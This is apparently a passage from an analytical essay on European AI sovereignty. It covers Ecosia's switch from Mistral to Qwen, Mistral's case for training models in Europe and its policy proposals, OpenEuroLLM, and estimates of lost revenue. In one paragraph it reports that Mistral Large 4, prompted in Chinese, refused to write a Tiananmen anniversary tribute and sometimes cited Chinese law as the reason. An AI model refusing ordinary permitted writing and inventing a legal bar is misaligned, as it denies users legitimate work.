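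European officials also disagree about what counts as European. *EU Parliament to switch to French search engine from Google* (Foo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission prepared measures on chips, cloud computing and AI under the slogan "Buy and Use European". A public body that follows the slogan could reasonably go by where the host is based and accept Qwen on a server in Munich, or it could go by where the developer is based and accept only European models.

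German minister Karsten Wildberger has moved towards the looser definition. In the 2025 declaration, he said, "We want to rely on European digital solutions". On 1 November 2026, he told the broadcaster ARD that some American suppliers now offered sovereign services that would not leak data. The German digital policy commentator Beckedahl replied in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung* (2026) that a German subsidiary with German staff still belongs to its American parent and that the CLOUD Act covers subsidiaries. This objection does not apply to Ecosia's plan in the same way, because Alibaba neither owns the servers nor operates the model. Anyone who accepts Microsoft's German cloud as sovereign would have trouble explaining why Qwen at a German-owned host is not.

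### The case for training models in Europe

Mensch answered the supporters of adoption on 15 October in an essay entitled "Build or surrender". In Cornelißen's summary, Mensch argues that Europe already left the main internet platforms to others, and that European companies now pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year. He also argues that the owner of an AI model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw a version, and that states need to inspect and adapt the systems they use and be sure of keeping access to them.

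Published weights meet several of these demands. Mensch accepts that users can download, run and inspect open models. But he wrote that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," and objects that users don't decide what the developer releases next, when, or under which licence.

This is right about future models, but it also applies to Mistral's customers. Cornelißen gives the example of Large 4, which Mistral announced as an open-weight model on 6 October. On 26 October, users were still waiting for the weights and did not know the licence. Mistral published the weights three days later. European governments can influence a French developer more easily than a Chinese one, but a company like Ecosia has no more say over Mistral's next release than over Alibaba's.

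Mensch's warning about American models supports both sides. *Mistral-Chef* (Löw, 2026) reports that Mensch sees a risk of European firms losing access to the best American models if the US treats AI as a weapon of war. A European developer would reduce that risk. So would a stock of downloaded Chinese models, as long as they are good enough and their developers keep publishing them.

Mensch can more easily defend training models as insurance in case Chinese labs stop releasing theirs openly. Mistral's research and development budget of €1 billion for 2026 is about 0.4% of the €260 billion that he says European companies pay American suppliers each year. Europe could afford this, but how much it would protect Europe depends on how far behind the resulting model is and whether the researchers could catch up if they suddenly had to.

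The cultural argument for European training, which Mensch also raised before the French inquiry, is weaker than it first appears. Mendès France found that Large 4, when prompted in Chinese, refused to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes gave Chinese law as the reason. Mistral surely did not intend this. Training a model in Europe does not prevent such behaviour, though a European developer is freer to correct it than a Chinese one.

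### What Mistral asks governments to do

*European AI: A playbook to own it*, a policy paper by Mistral AI, emphasises the conditions for building AI companies. It proposes a four-year EU work visa for AI specialists, processed within 15 working days, and a fund for 500 joint doctorates a year between universities and companies. It also calls for simpler rules and less overlap between the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. Universities would receive some of the computing capacity in public AI centres for their students.

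These measures could also help companies that only run or adapt models. Mistral itself treats slow adoption as a problem, writing that only 12% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU use AI, compared with 25% in the US. The two figures come from different surveys, so the real gap may be larger or smaller. Europe can support both training and adoption, though they compete for some of the same public money and attention.

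According to the paper, Europe accounts for just 5% of global venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the US and around 40% for China. A European company that needs billions of euros to train models will therefore have great difficulty raising them all without the foreign investors Kroll complained about. Mistral would be more sovereign by his standard if it raised less money, but it would then fall further behind, which was his other complaint.

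Mensch also calls for Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI", which would require governments to buy from companies like Mistral. The German government's statement that it had no current plans to do so therefore hurts Mistral's strategy more than losing Ecosia does. Unlike Ecosia, a government can sign a contract for many years and give other public bodies confidence in a supplier.

### Publicly funded models and OpenEuroLLM

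Europe can also train models without relying on one company. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres coordinated by Charles University in Prague, started work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. The consortium plans to cover all official EU languages and to publish its data and training methods along with the weights. Publishing these would preserve knowledge about how to train models, which a company can't obtain by downloading Qwen.

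Judging by its name, OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B has about nine billion weights, fewer than half as many as Mistral Small 3.2. At two bytes each, they would take up about 18 gigabytes, so Ecosia could host the model cheaply. Small models suit simple summaries, but Ecosia would have to test whether this one writes them accurately enough. It can't replace the large models that governments mean when they talk about the frontier. Mistral's research budget for 2026 alone is about 27 times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget.

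### How much business Mistral lost

Neither company has published the value of the contract, but the available figures allow a rough estimate:

share of Mistral's revenue = Ecosia's yearly payments ÷ Mistral's yearly revenue

Mistral hoped to reach annual revenue of more than $1 billion by the end of 2026. The table uses three assumptions about Ecosia's payments, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

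| Assumption | Yearly payments | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 answers a day from Small 4 at list price | $0.13 million | 0.013% |
| Ten times as many answers | $1.26 million | 0.13% |
| As much as Ecosia once paid Exa | $3.6 million | 0.36% |

The last figure is probably too high, since Exa supplied web search as well as summaries. User growth is unlikely to have changed the result much. Ecosia had 20 million users in January 2025, according to The Star's *European search engines seek domestic control, taking on Google* (2025), and gave the same number in October 2026, though each user may now ask the AI more questions. Even if Mistral reached only half its revenue target, Ecosia's share of its revenue would stay below 1%. On the middle assumption, Mistral would have to lose almost 80 customers of Ecosia's size to lose a tenth of its target revenue.

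Unlike Ecosia, investors and larger customers were moving toward Mistral, with the September funding round and the wider Microsoft partnership that ntv's *Microsoft und französisches KI-Unternehmen Mistral bauen Partnerschaft aus* (2026) reported in July. Neither proves that Mistral's models are good, since investors may value the company's political position and Microsoft benefits from offering its customers a European option.

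Kroll's complaint about overloaded servers suggests that Mistral had more demand than it could handle, at least at busy times. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold in the coming year, according to Cornelißen. More servers would fix the overloading but not the model's quality. The complaint about quality should worry Mistral more, because every customer who uses Small 4 gets the same weights, while Ecosia's capacity problems may have been specific to its contract.

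### What other organisations chose

Under a September partnership with Mistral, Mozilla would offer Small 4 as an option in Smart Window, an AI assistant it was testing in its Firefox browser. Ecosia had reportedly been using the same model for Chat. Users in the US and Canada would get the model first, and Mozilla was extending the test to France with support for French. Mozilla said it had evaluated the model's performance, including in several languages, but published no scores.

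Mozilla's decision is only a partial counterexample to Kroll's verdict on quality. Smart Window users can choose from several other models, so Mozilla risks little if Mistral's is slow or weak. Mozilla's emphasis on choice also gives it a reason to include a European open-weight model even if another model scores higher. Ecosia made Mistral its main supplier, so it had to accept Mistral's failures or fall back on OpenAI.

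SAP is a better example of the kind of customer Mistral wants. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* (2026) describes how SAP runs a large Mistral model on infrastructure it operates, for customers such as Swiss Federal Railways. Mistral says this reduced repetitive support queries by 80%. SAP's arrangement keeps the model off Mistral's busy servers, which would have solved one of Ecosia's main problems.

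Other organisations have made similar or opposite choices:

| Organisation | Choice | Compared with Ecosia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Infomaniak, Switzerland | Runs its assistant partly on Qwen, with its own filters | Similar |
| Mistral | Sells access to the Chinese model GLM alongside its own | Partly similar |
| SAP, Germany | Runs Mistral's models on its own infrastructure | Same separation of developer and host, but a European developer |
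| Mozilla, US | Offers Small 4 among several models | Adds Mistral instead of leaving it |
| European Parliament | Made Qwant its default search engine in place of Google | European supplier, but for search rather than AI models |

The French state promotes Mistral as a partner for its administration, yet Mendès France reports that French government computers also run Chinese models. Ecosia attracted attention because it announced its choice in public and criticised Mistral by name, but other European organisations had run Chinese models before it.

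All these cases are exceptions to the more common reliance on American AI models. The German digital association Bitkom surveyed 603 companies and found that most of the AI models they used came from American suppliers, according to 环球网. The many companies that never left those suppliers matter far more for European policy than one search engine's switch from a French model to Chinese ones.
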